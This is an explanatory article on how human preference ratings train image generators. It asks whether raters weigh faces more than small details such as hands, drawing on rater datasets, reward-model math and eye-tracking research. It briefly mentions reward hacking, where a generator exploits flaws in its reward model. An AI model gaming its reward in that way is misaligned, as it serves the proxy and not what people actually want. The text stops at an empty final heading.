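# Rater preferences in human feedback for image models: why faces count for more than small anatomical details

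## How do human ratings train an image model?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney made the technology popular in 2022, and current examples include FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-2. Developers train such a model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns what things look like and which words describe them from a very large collection of captioned pictures. In preference-based training, developers adjust the pretrained model to produce more of what people like. They learn what people like from raters, who can be paid annotators or ordinary users. Raters usually compare two or more pictures made from the same prompt and pick the best one.

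Raters compare whole pictures, so a portrait with a lovely face and six fingers on one hand may well beat a portrait with five fingers and a blank stare. Training then uses the six-fingered portrait as the good example. Image models had a reputation for bad hands for years, and one possible explanation is that raters care about faces, or notice them, far more than small anatomical details.

### From captioned pictures to a tuned model

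Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To pretrain a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Each round of training adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. After enough rounds, the network can generate a picture from a prompt by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 40 steps.

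The captioned pictures come largely from the web. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a public collection of several billion image–caption pairs. Training on these pictures rewards a model for producing pleasing images, or the right number of legs, only to the extent that the training pictures have those qualities. The results in early 2023 were rough. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) complained of both awkward limbs and awkward facial expressions, so faces were a problem then too.

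Image models now go through more stages of training between pretraining and release than they used to. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly typical sequence. After pretraining, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning on examples closer to what users ask for. It is then trained on preferences, some from humans and some from other models, and finally on the scores that automatic scorers give its newly generated images. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes much the same order and reserves the automatic scorers for small refinements. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most open-weight models on LMArena's image leaderboard, where visitors vote between two models' pictures, have gone through some form of this training.

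### What raters look at

Companies mostly keep their ratings to themselves, so what outsiders know comes from a handful of public datasets.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for people who already wanted to make pictures. A user types a prompt, gets two pictures and sees the instruction, "Click the image you personally prefer." The user clicks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one and repeats the process until the user changes the prompt. The team also tried showing four pictures at once and pairs without a tie option, but pairs with ties produced better agreement between raters and kept people more engaged. They mention no time limit or display size, though they did ban users who judged unreasonably fast. When they wrote the paper, the app had logged 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users.

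To build the dataset ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional company and gave them a long manual. Annotators saw four to nine pictures for each prompt. They first rated each picture from 1 to 7 on match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for particular faults. One box was for "body problems", meaning incoherent or abnormally shaped body parts, and annotators ticked it for about 21% of pictures. They then dragged the pictures into five slots from best to worst, with at most two in each slot.

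The manual puts fidelity and harmlessness above match with the prompt in most cases, but its fidelity scale is somewhat forgiving. A mark of 1 is for an obvious error that seriously spoils the picture. A mark of 4 is for obvious mistakes that do no harm, for example a car whose tires are detached from the body in an otherwise coherent picture. An annotator who followed this scale exactly would give a plainly visible fault, such as a malformed hand, a middling mark if the picture as a whole still looked good.

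The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) has gone through three main versions. For the first, Wu, Sun and their co-authors used the chat history of a Discord server rather than hiring raters. A bot on the server answered each prompt with up to four pictures, and they counted the one the user sent back for refinement as the favorite. For the second, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labelers and seven checkers. One labeler ranked each group of four training pictures, which came from different models and occasionally included a photograph. Ranking four pictures gives six pairs, so the 107,515 groups yielded 645,090 comparisons. The test set added another 153,000.

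Labelers had to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both image quality and match with the prompt. They had to rank a badly distorted or blurry image lower even if it matched the prompt better. In one worked example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and the correct ranking puts a cat with elf ears above an image with severe structural faults. Many of the images were small by current standards. Stable Diffusion's were 512 by 512 pixels, and those from several older models in the test set were 256 by 256. Wu and colleagues note that they did not study how resolution affects preferences.

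Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, aimed for scale and agreement in the third version of the dataset, HPDv3. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. To qualify, annotators had to answer correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had already judged. The instruction, printed in the supplement, lists fineness of detail, text, artistry and aesthetics as things to consider, and ends with "choose the one you prefer". Annotators also had to disregard image size. The supplement gives timings for only two pairs, with averages of 9.56 and 5.74 seconds and the fastest answers at around one second. Two pairs is very little evidence, but if they are typical, annotators looked at the images only briefly before choosing.

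Ma and colleagues then kept only annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95% for training. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes many pairs that differ only in something small, since annotators would disagree on those.

The table puts the collections side by side. The image totals for Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB come from a comparison by Ma and colleagues.

| Dataset | Raters | What one rater judged | Images | Comparisons |
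|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (2023) | Discord users | best of two to four | 98,807 | 25,205 choices |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | web app users | two pictures, ties allowed | about 638,000 | 583,747 for training |
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | trained annotators | four to nine pictures in five slots | about 50,000 | 136,892 |
| HPD v2 (2023) | hired labelers | four pictures in order (nine or ten in the test set) | 433,760 | 798,090 |
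| HPDv3 (2025) | annotators, plus Midjourney users' own choices | mostly two pictures | 1.08 million | 1.17 million |

The instructions to raters differ between datasets, and Mannering and colleagues found that wording makes some difference to how people rank faces. In every dataset, though, the rater's final answer is about the picture as a whole.

Four of the five datasets date from 2023, and their pictures come from models that are long out of date. They no longer represent what image models produce, but researchers still train on them. *Linear-DPO* (2026) uses the second release of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs, and calls it the standard dataset of previous work. *Seeing Through Preferences* (November 2026) still names Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD as the primary source of supervision. Even for the HPSv3 scorer, nearly half of the roughly 1.5 million training pairs came from these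 datasets: 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2 and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB.

*HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a newer dataset, HPDv3++, with 212,000 image pairs generated entirely by Qwen-Image. Each pair has two labels, one for following the prompt and one for aesthetics. Some groups use vision-language models instead of people to compare images. Human preference is also no longer the only training signal. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes it as common to finish by training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an object is in the requested position. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports tuning FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4 on a preference score and separate rewards for qualities such as faithfulness to the prompt. For the preference score, its reproducible version uses PickScore, which Kirstain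 and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic in 2023.

### Turning choices into scores

A pile of choices covers only the pictures in the pile. To get from there to a judgment on new pictures, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Give each picture a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers picture A to picture B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

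The probability that a rater prefers one picture to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1 (e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73), 88% when the gap is 2, and 95% when the gap is 3. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the win rate. A picture that wins 60% of its comparisons against another has a score only 0.4 higher, and that one number combines all the reasons raters had for their choices.

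A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a picture and outputs a score. Developers train it on preference pairs (two pictures for the same prompt, with a label for the winner) and adjust it until its scores give the actual labels a high probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores the labelled winner 1 point above the loser, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores the winner 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31. Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. Ma and colleagues have their network output a spread as well as a score, to reduce the effect of doubtful labels. The models also score reduced copies of the pictures. Wu and colleagues shrink each picture to 224 pixels a side, and Ma and colleagues resize theirs to 448.

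No reward model could match the labels perfectly, because raters disagree with each other. Two annotators picked the same winner about 65% of the time on ImageRewardDB's pictures and 78% of the time on HPD v2's. Choosing at random would give 50%.

### Two routes into the generator

One way to use the labels is to train a reward model and then tune the generator to produce pictures that score high. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the generator as it was before tuning. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general form of this objective, which balances raising the expected reward against the penalty. Without some such restraint, the generator can start producing strange pictures that happen to score well.

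There are several ways to train a generator toward higher scores. In 2023, Wu, Sun and their co-authors used an indirect method. They used their scorer to sort generated pictures into good and bad, and added the words "Weird image." to the start of the bad pictures' captions. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both groups and steered it away from that phrase when generating new pictures. Xu and colleagues used a more direct method. They found that their reward model could tell good pictures from bad after about 30 of the 40 denoising steps, so they stopped at a random late step, scored the predicted picture, and worked backward through the network to find which parameter changes would raise the score. A common method now is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the generator makes a batch of pictures for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the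 above-average ones more likely.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several drawbacks of this route: instability, the need for fresh samples at every update, and the expense of running several large models together. It also notes that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so the generator can exploit the reward model's flaws, a problem known as reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) scores pictures with the generator's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. A picture's score is β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the reference model), plus a term that is the same for every picture made from that prompt. The constant β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the reference model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two pictures' scores, so the shared term cancels and the formula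 becomes a training objective for the generator itself. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on the pairs.

A diffusion model offers no easy way to compute the probability of a finished picture, so Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for image models, uses a stand-in. It adds noise to both pictures in a pair and measures how well the generator predicts that noise, just as in pretraining. Training then lowers the error on the winner relative to the error on the loser, with both errors measured against the reference model's. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tried this and report in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) that the tuned models generally made more attractive pictures with better spelling. Lettering can be a small part of a picture, so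 labels on whole pictures can apparently improve small details, at least ones that people read.

### One label for the whole picture

Both routes train on a prompt, two pictures, and a record of which picture won. Suppose the prompt asks for a violinist. Picture A has a warm, lifelike face and six fingers on the bow hand. Picture B has a correct hand and slightly misaligned eyes, and the rater picks A. The label doesn't show that the rater chose based on the eyes and never looked at the bow hand. A reward model can lower its penalty on this pair by favoring anything that distinguishes A from B, including the extra finger. Diffusion-DPO computes the squared error over every part of both pictures, so an update that makes A's face more likely also makes A's hand more likely.

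A single pair can teach a reward model the wrong lesson about hands, but hundreds of thousands of pairs can correct it. Extra fingers will appear in both winning and losing pictures, and if pictures with extra fingers lose somewhat more often, other things being equal, the model can learn that pattern. How strongly it does so depends on how often an extra finger changes a rater's choice. If raters overlook the finger in nine pairs out of ten, those nine labels carry no information about whether people want it there.

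More detailed ratings would help only if training used the detail. HPDv3++ has separate labels for prompt-following and aesthetics, but each covers the whole picture, unlike heatmaps or questions about individual parts. ImageRewardDB included a tick box for body problems, but the penalty Xu and colleagues used to train their reward model depends only on how annotators ranked the pictures. Annotators had to keep that ranking consistent with their marks, so a malformed limb could still lower a picture's rank, but only as far as it lowered the annotator's opinion of the whole picture.

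## Do raters weigh faces more than hands?

To compare how much bad hands and bad faces lower a picture's rating, researchers need data on which parts of each picture are faulty and how much people liked the whole picture. Few public datasets contain both. Those that do were collected for other purposes, so researchers have to work out the comparison from details in the datasets' tables.

### A checklist for each picture

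*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. To let people see what makes up a score, its reward model splits the judgment of a picture into 61 questions about composition, image quality, fidelity, safety, emotion and match with the prompt.

Trained annotators first graded 48,000 pictures, a third each from ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2. They graded hands as perfect, mostly correct, or having minor, obvious or serious errors, with a separate option for pictures without hands. Each step on the scale then becomes a yes-or-no question. For example, a hand with minor errors gets a yes for avoiding obvious errors and a no for being essentially correct. The top two grades for faces are "very beautiful" and "beautiful", so only two of the questions about faces concern correctness, compared with four for hands. Annotators agreed on about 89% of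 the yes-or-no results.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model, CogVLM2, to answer the questions. Everything after this point uses the model's answers, not the annotators'. A picture's score is a weighted sum,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. To find the weights, Xu and colleagues took 44,000 pairs in which people had already picked a winner, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB. They then ran a logistic regression on the pairs, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a checklist supplying the score, so a question's weight is the score gap it creates when one picture gets a yes and the other a no. If both pictures get the same answer, the question drops out.

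The table shows the rows on faces, bodies and hands. Accuracy is how often the model's answer was correct on a separate set of 1,209 pictures. Correlation is the rank correlation between the answer and people's preference, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Question | Accuracy | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face:** is there one? | 96.2% | 0.110 | none |
| very beautiful? | 65.5% | −0.046 | 0 |
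| beautiful? | 56.9% | −0.006 | 0 |
| avoids errors? | 57.6% | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| avoids serious errors? | 91.6% | 0.132 | 0.077 |
| **Body:** is there one? | 93.1% | 0.090 | none |
| completely correct? | 61.3% | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| avoids errors? | 59.0% | 0.129 | 0 |
| avoids obvious errors? | 82.6% | 0.135 | 0.055 |
| avoids serious errors? | 90.8% | 0.121 | 0.030 |
| **Hands:** are there any? | 93.3% | 0.022 | none |
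| perfect? | 90.2% | −0.015 | 0.072 |
| essentially correct? | 25.8% | 0.059 | 0 |
| avoid obvious errors? | 38.0% | 0.066 | 0 |
| avoid serious errors? | 77.3% | 0.048 | 0 |

Judging by the correlations, raters weigh faces much more than hands. Preference correlates at 0.132 with avoiding serious face errors and at 0.048 with avoiding serious hand errors. Both correlations are weak compared with the 0.284 for avoiding blur.

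The regression weights are much closer, totaling 0.108 for faces and 0.072 for hands. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a picture that passes every weighted face question would beat an otherwise identical picture that fails them all 52.7% of the time. The figure for hands is 51.8%. Both are close to 50%, which is hard to believe for a seriously malformed face, so the regression probably misses much of the effect.

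Matching the prompt has a weight of 2.354, which would give a perfect match a 91% chance of being preferred to a complete mismatch. Comparing this weight with those for faces is a bit unfair, because a separate scorer, VQAScore, grades prompt match on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and two pictures made from the same prompt probably don't often differ by the full range. A difference of 0.05 is worth about 0.12, slightly more than all the face questions together. Prompt match does seem to matter more than faces or hands (its correlation, 0.297, is the highest of any question), but probably not 20 or 30 times more, as the raw weights suggest.

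Facial beauty apparently has no effect here, whereas Mannering and colleagues found that people favor attractive faces even when fidelity is equal or lower. The null result is weak evidence, though, because the model answered the beauty questions correctly only 57% to 66% of the time.

### Trouble with the hand questions

The model was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were essentially correct and 38% of the time about whether they avoided obvious errors, while guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues trained it on roughly equal numbers of yes and no examples for each question, so it may have kept answering yes on test pictures where most hands were in fact wrong. If so, its answers were nearly the same for every picture and couldn't track preference, however much raters care about hands.

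Noise also affects the question about serious errors, which the model answered correctly 91.6% of the time for faces and 77.3% for hands. If yes and no are equally common, and wrong answers fall equally in both directions and are unrelated to which picture people liked, an error rate of e multiplies a correlation by 1 − 2e. Correcting for this raises the face figure from 0.132 to 0.16 and the hand figure from 0.048 to 0.09, so the ratio of faces to hands falls from 2.8 to 1.8. These assumptions are crude, and the same correction gives an absurd 0.74 for the question about whether faces avoid errors. Still, because the answers for hands are noisier, they would tend to understate the effect of hands more than that of faces.

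The correlations may also partly reflect whether a picture contains a face. Containing a face correlates with preference at 0.110, nearly as much as avoiding serious face errors, while containing hands correlates at only 0.022. If pictures without a face are scored as "no" on the face questions, much of the 0.132 correlation could reflect a preference for pictures with faces. Xu and colleagues leave out questions that don't apply to a picture when they predict preferences, but it's less clear how they treated them in the correlations.

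The regression gives hands two thirds as much weight as faces, but that is weak evidence that raters do the same. The entire hand weight comes from "Are the human hands perfect?", a question whose answer has essentially no correlation with preference. The model's 90% accuracy on that question isn't reassuring either, because if perfect hands are rare, a model can get 90% by nearly always answering no.

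Individual weights are also unreliable because the questions overlap. For example, any face with no errors also has no serious errors. If these two questions always got the same answer, the regression would predict every choice equally well whether it gave 0.108 to one and nothing to the other or split it evenly. When the overlap is strong but incomplete, one split fits the data better than the others, but often only slightly, and a different split might fit another sample of pairs better.

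Ratings of different body parts also overlap. A generator that draws hands badly probably draws faces and limbs badly as well, and an annotator who sees seven fingers may not call the body "completely correct". Some of the effect of hands may therefore be counted in the body questions, which have the largest total of the three groups (0.167).

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when some weights came out negative, as if avoiding a fault made a picture less popular. They attributed this to correlations among the answers, set the negative weights to zero, and repeated the fit until the weights settled. In the end, 27 of the 55 weights were zero. One of these was the weight for avoiding very coarse details, even though its correlation of 0.247 is higher than that of any face or hand question. Raters evidently do care about coarse detail, so other questions must already carry the same information.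 The three zeros in the hand rows could have a similar explanation.

The finished scorer still predicts people's choices well, with 81.7% accuracy on HPD v2's test pairs. But a regression can predict winners well even when the weights it assigns to its inputs are almost arbitrary.

### Raters who scored anatomy themselves

Having people answer the questions can avoid the model's mistakes. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) did this in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, another study that appeared at AAAI in 2026. They generated pictures with leading open models, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3, and more than 40 AI researchers compared about 30 pairs each. For every pair, the rater marked on five-point scales which picture was better overall and which was better on aesthetics, style, composition, artifacts, anatomy and the presence of the requested objects.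 Raters could choose "not relevant" for anything that didn't apply.

Overall ratings correlated strongly with anatomy and with every other attribute except the presence of the requested objects. This counts against the idea that raters barely care about anatomical errors.

It is weaker evidence about hands, though. Raters had to judge "better anatomy/object shape", with no deformation or missing parts, so the rating also covered distorted faces and objects such as a misshapen bicycle. Having to rate anatomy probably also made people look at it more closely than they would in an ordinary comparison. And since the same person gave all the ratings for a pair, liking one picture overall could have raised its ratings on everything.

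Only one person rated each pair, so Parthasarathy and colleagues couldn't check agreement pair by pair. They grouped the ratings by image generator and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was well above 0 for all seven ratings, though lower for style and artifacts, where people often chose "not relevant". The ranking of generators correlated at 0.87 with that of ImgSys, a much larger public voting site. College students also rated a subset. Their ratings correlated with the AI researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute, and Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. The AI researchers' preferences therefore don't seem unusual, although a kappa of 0.34 is only modest agreement.

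The weak result for requested objects conflicts with VisionReward, where prompt match had by far the largest weight. This may be because VisionReward's pairs include output from older generators that often missed the prompt. If nearly all the newer pictures contain the requested objects, raters can rarely use that to choose between them. A fault's correlation with preference depends on how often two pictures differ in it, as well as on how much people mind it.

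Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could recognize bad anatomy in isolation. They rendered 50,000 images of a 3D human body, half with normal joint positions and half with abnormal ones, and asked the models whether the anatomy was correct. GPT-4o got 51.6% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, both close to guessing. Even the best model they fine-tuned reached only 57.6%. The models tended to reject possible poses, such as running or kicking a ball. When asked to estimate joint angles first, the models gave reasonable angles, but their accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%.

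These 2024 models are well out of date, but so is the model that filled in VisionReward's checklist, and its trouble with hands fits the same pattern. The human evaluator scored 78.2%, so even a person whose only task was to judge the anatomy got about one figure in five wrong.

### Labels for each body part

Labels for each body part can separate faces from hands, which a single rating for anatomy can't do. *AGHI-QA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides such labels for 4,000 pictures of people made by 10 generators. Twenty-three people scored the pictures for quality. Three annotators then marked whether the face, body, arms, hands, legs and feet were visible and whether each was distorted. Hands and feet had a large proportion of the distortions. Li and colleagues used the data to compare generators and to train an automatic assessor. The data could also be used to repeat VisionReward's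 regression with human labels in place of a model's answers, which would remove one of that regression's main weaknesses.

Hands would still be a problem for such a regression because so many of them are distorted. Li and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf vision-language models, and four of them identified hand distortion correctly only 10% to 14% of the time. A model that always answered "not distorted" would be right 10% of the time if nine hands in ten were distorted, and that is probably roughly what happened. The models scored around 50% on faces, so by the same reasoning, about half the faces were distorted.

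With base rates like these, preference would correlate more strongly with faces than with hands even if raters cared about both equally. If nine hands in ten are distorted, only 18% of random pairs of pictures have good hands in one and bad hands in the other (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If half of all faces are distorted, 50% of pairs differ in this way. With equal and fairly small effects on preference, the correlation for faces would be about 1.7 times as high. Together with the rough correction for noisy answers, this would account for nearly all of the gap in VisionReward's correlations. This is only an illustration, since VisionReward used different pictures and serious errors are rarer than errors in general.

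Bad hands are common in other collections too. *ArtifactLens* (2026) counts the labels in five benchmarks of faulty images. Hand labels are the most common in every benchmark, appearing on 24% to 63% of images. Face labels appear on 30% of images in one benchmark, compared with 39% for hands, and on 6% in another, compared with 32% for hands.

In *Human-Activity AGV Quality Assessment*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared distortions in body parts with viewers' scores, but for AI-generated videos rather than images. They collected 6,000 short clips of human activity from 15 generators. Eighty viewers scored the people's appearance, the continuity of their movements and the overall quality, and five experts voted on which body parts were distorted. The team then correlated each part's distortion label with the scores, using only clips in which that part was visible.

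Face distortion had the strongest link to the score for human appearance. This is the most direct support for the premise, since people supplied both the labels and the scores. The viewers watched on calibrated 4K monitors under controlled lighting, in sessions kept short to prevent fatigue, so they were more likely to spot a bad hand than someone comparing two pictures in a few seconds. However, the links were weaker for overall quality, which is closer to what raters judge in a preference dataset.

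The scoring guide may have tilted the result toward faces, because it tells viewers to consider the face at all five levels for human appearance and never mentions hands. Clips that showed legs and feet often scored lower on all three measures, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how badly the generators drew them. Viewers may therefore have penalized faults in smaller parts too, although clips that show the feet also tend to show more of the body and more movement.

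For some generators, including VideoCrafter2, the correlation for hands and feet ran opposite to the usual direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that viewers were paying more attention to faces and other prominent areas. This may be right, but 311 of the 324 VideoCrafter2 clips with visible hands had distorted ones, so the result for hands depends on only 13 clips with good hands. OpenAI's Sora has the reverse problem with faces. It distorted them in only 3 of 400 clips, compared with 85 of 391 for hands, so any correlation for its faces would depend on those three clips.

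### How far the premise holds

Raters probably give faces more weight than hands, but nobody has shown that the difference is large. VisionReward and the video study both rank faces above hands. The size of the gap is uncertain because bad hands were harder for VisionReward's model to identify and were often too common to distinguish preferred outputs from rejected ones.

The contrast may also depend more on the size of the body part than on whether it is a face. In VisionReward, avoiding obvious body errors correlates with preference at 0.135 and avoiding serious ones at 0.121, about the same as for faces. If so, raters mind a twisted torso or a missing leg about as much as a ruined face, and give less weight only to errors in small parts. That would also fit the strong link Parthasarathy and colleagues found between anatomy and overall ratings.

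None of these studies had ordinary raters choose between two pictures that differed only in the hand or only in the face. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether raters notice a sixth finger and don't much mind it, or miss it because they are looking at the face.

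## Why do raters notice faces before small details?

Overlooking a fault and tolerating it can have the same effect on a picture's rating. Suppose a sixth finger cuts a picture's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 30% when a rater sees it, but raters see it in only one comparison out of five. The picture still wins 46% of the time. A slightly stiff smile that every rater sees and few care about might also lower the picture's chance to 46%. The two faults would have the same weight in a preference dataset, even though raters strongly dislike the sixth finger when they see it.

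Vision research is more useful for explaining what people notice than how much it bothers them. It shows where people look in a picture, in what order, and what they can make out away from the spot they are looking at. It can't give the notice rate for a sixth finger (the share of comparisons in which raters see the fault when it's there).

### Where people look first

People look at a picture in short pauses, called fixations, separated by quick jumps, called saccades. They see fine detail only near the point they are fixating, so a record of fixations roughly shows what they could have inspected.

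In *Predicting human gaze using low-level saliency combined with face detection* (2007), Cerf, Harel and colleagues tracked the eyes of seven people looking at ordinary photographs. The viewers saw each photograph for two seconds, then rated how interesting it was from 1 to 9. This is fairly close to what a preference rater does, since the viewers judged the whole picture and weren't told to look for anything in particular.

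The average face filled only 5% of the photograph, and no face was at the center, where viewers' eyes started. Even so, viewers fixated on a face first in 61.4% of trials with faces, and within their first two fixations in 88.9%. They typically took about a third of a second to look at a face.

Seven viewers is a small group, and photographers tend to put faces in prominent places. In *Faces and text attract gaze independent of the task*, Cerf, Frady and Koch (2009) addressed the placement problem by comparing faces with other regions, adjusting for size and position. People looked at faces 16.6 times as much as at comparable regions, and at text 11.1 times as much. They also had trouble not looking at faces and text, even when looking put them at a disadvantage. In his dissertation, *Competition and Attention in the Human Brain* (2009), Cerf reports that people told not to look at faces,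 text or cell phones found faces the hardest to avoid.

The result for text may help explain why preference-based training improved the spelling in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. If ratings depend on where raters look, a garbled shop sign should lower a picture's rating more than an equally small fault in a shoelace.

The viewer's task also affects how early faces draw the eye. In a second part of the 2007 experiment, viewers had two seconds to find a particular face or object, such as a banana or a toy car. Their first fixation landed on a face in only 24% of trials, much less often than when they had nothing to look for, though the figure rose to 77% by the third fixation.

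These experiments compared faces with everything else in the picture. *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes* is the best source for comparing faces with hands. It outlined the body parts of 1,136 people in 700 scenes, with separate outlines for hands, faces, eyes and mouths, and matched them to the fixations of 103 people who had viewed the scenes freely. Torsos and legs covered the most area, but faces drew more fixations. Relative to their size, eyes and mouths drew almost 10 times as many fixations as any other part of a person. Torsos ranked next after the head and face on this measure, so hands ranked lower still.

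The viewers varied about twofold in how much they looked at faces and tenfold in how much they looked at eyes. Some raters are probably much more likely than others to catch a bad hand.

People also look at hands that are doing something. In *Why are you looking at me?*, viewers spent around 70% of their time looking at an actor's face during a monologue. When the actor made a cup of tea or performed magic tricks, this fell to nearly 20%, and viewers mostly watched the hands. Movement must explain some of the difference, and generated pictures don't move, but raters may well still look more at a violinist's bow hand than at a hand resting on a table.

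Faces also draw more attention in some settings than in others. UNSW's *Why faces might not be as attention-grabbing as we think* describes an experiment in which 30 people wore eye trackers on a 20-minute walk and looked at the faces of only 16% of the people they passed. Raters, however, look at pictures on screens, where the preference for faces is strongest.

### Speed and competition

The eyes can move toward a face before a viewer has time to think. Crouzet, Kirchner and Thorpe (2010), in *Fast saccades towards faces*, flashed two photographs side by side and measured how soon people's eyes moved toward the target. The earliest reliable movements toward faces came after 100 to 110 milliseconds, compared with 120 to 130 for animals in an earlier experiment. When the other photograph showed a vehicle, viewers couldn't fully control these fast movements, even when told which photograph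 to look at. Other researchers have found the same bias toward faces many times since.

Such speed leaves little time for recognizing anything. A follow-up, *Low-level cues and ultra-fast face detection*, tested whether people rely on how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains. Making the photographs match in this respect significantly changed how well people detected faces. If these patterns are enough to attract the eye, a badly drawn face may attract it almost as fast as a good one, and the viewer then looks directly at the bad drawing. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't test badly drawn faces.

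A rater choosing between two similar pictures also has to spot differences, which people are surprisingly bad at. If a blank screen briefly separates two versions of a scene, viewers can miss that an airplane has lost an engine. Ro, Russell and Lavie (2001) used this effect in *Changing Faces* to compare faces with other things. Each display had six photographs arranged around the center: a face, food, clothing, a musical instrument, an appliance and a plant. Two displays alternated, each lasting 533 milliseconds, with an 83-millisecond blank in between. In half the trials, one item changed into another of the same kind, such as one woman's face into another's. Twelve people had up to 20 seconds to report whether anything had changed.

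Participants spotted changes to faces faster and more accurately than changes to any other category. The faces resembled each other more than the appliances did, which should have made changes to them harder to spot. A different group of 12 people, shown one item at a time, was slower with faces than with anything else. The advantage for faces also disappeared when all six photographs were turned upside down. Ro and colleagues concluded that faces have priority when several things compete for attention, and that simple visual contrast can't explain it.

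A serious alternative explanation is that the face stood out only because it was the one face among five objects in every display. Other researchers later reversed the arrangement, with one object among several faces, and people spotted changes to the object more readily. These researchers argued that the odd one out has the advantage and that faces may not be special for detecting changes at all.

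Both explanations predict much the same thing for a portrait, because a picture of one person has one face surrounded by clothes, furniture and background. Their predictions differ for a picture of a crowd. If raters notice a face because it is the odd one out, faces in a crowd should lose much of their advantage, and a rater might notice a strange object before a strange face.

The participants didn't realize they were better with faces, which they ranked as the second hardest of the six categories. A rater who sincerely reports checking the whole picture could be just as wrong, so asking raters what they looked at is a poor way to find out what they missed.

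### Why a glance can't count fingers

A rater looking at a face still sees the rest of the picture, including the hands, but peripheral vision is bad at separating things that are close together. A letter off to one side can be easy to read on its own but hard to identify when other letters flank it. Vision scientists call this crowding. It is different from blur, which would make the letter hard to read even on its own.

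Herman Bouma, who studied it with letters in 1970, found that the space needed between items grows with their distance from the point of fixation. According to Bouma's rule, people need a gap of roughly half that distance:

required spacing ≈ 0.5 × distance from fixation

Both quantities are angles at the viewer's eye. The factor of a half is approximate and varies with the viewer and direction, but it is good enough for an estimate.

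A picture 15 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away spans about 14 degrees. If it is 1,024 pixels wide, fingers 12 pixels apart are about 0.17 degrees apart. Suppose the viewer is looking at a face and the hand is 7 degrees away, half the width of the picture. By Bouma's rule, the fingers would need to be about 3.5 degrees apart for the viewer to tell them apart, which is about 20 times their actual spacing. The viewer can tell there is something like a hand there, but can't count its fingers without looking at it.

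A bigger screen wouldn't solve this, because doubling the size of the picture doubles both the gap between the fingers and the distance from the face to the hand. The fingers are still 20 times too close together. If they are 12 pixels apart, the viewer has to move their eyes to within about 24 pixels of them, which in practice means looking straight at them.

Crowding also affects the parts of a face, so a viewer looking at the hand might miss a misaligned eye. But the gaze experiments show that viewers nearly always look at the face, usually in the first second, which puts an eye that sits slightly too low at the point of sharpest vision. Crowding doesn't hide a large error such as a missing leg the way it can hide an error in a finger, because the viewer doesn't have to separate several small, similar things to see it. This fits VisionReward's finding that serious body errors correlate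 with preference about as strongly as serious face errors do.

Raters usually have time to look at hands if they want to. In one example from Cerf, Harel and colleagues, seven viewers made 49 fixations on a photograph in two seconds, or about 3.5 per viewer per second. At that rate, annotators had time for about 20 fixations on one of the two timed pairs in HPDv3 and 33 on the other, or at least 10 per picture, minus any used to read the prompt. The fastest annotators answered in around a second, which allows three or four fixations across both pictures, so they would probably see the two faces and very little else.

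### When people hunt for faults

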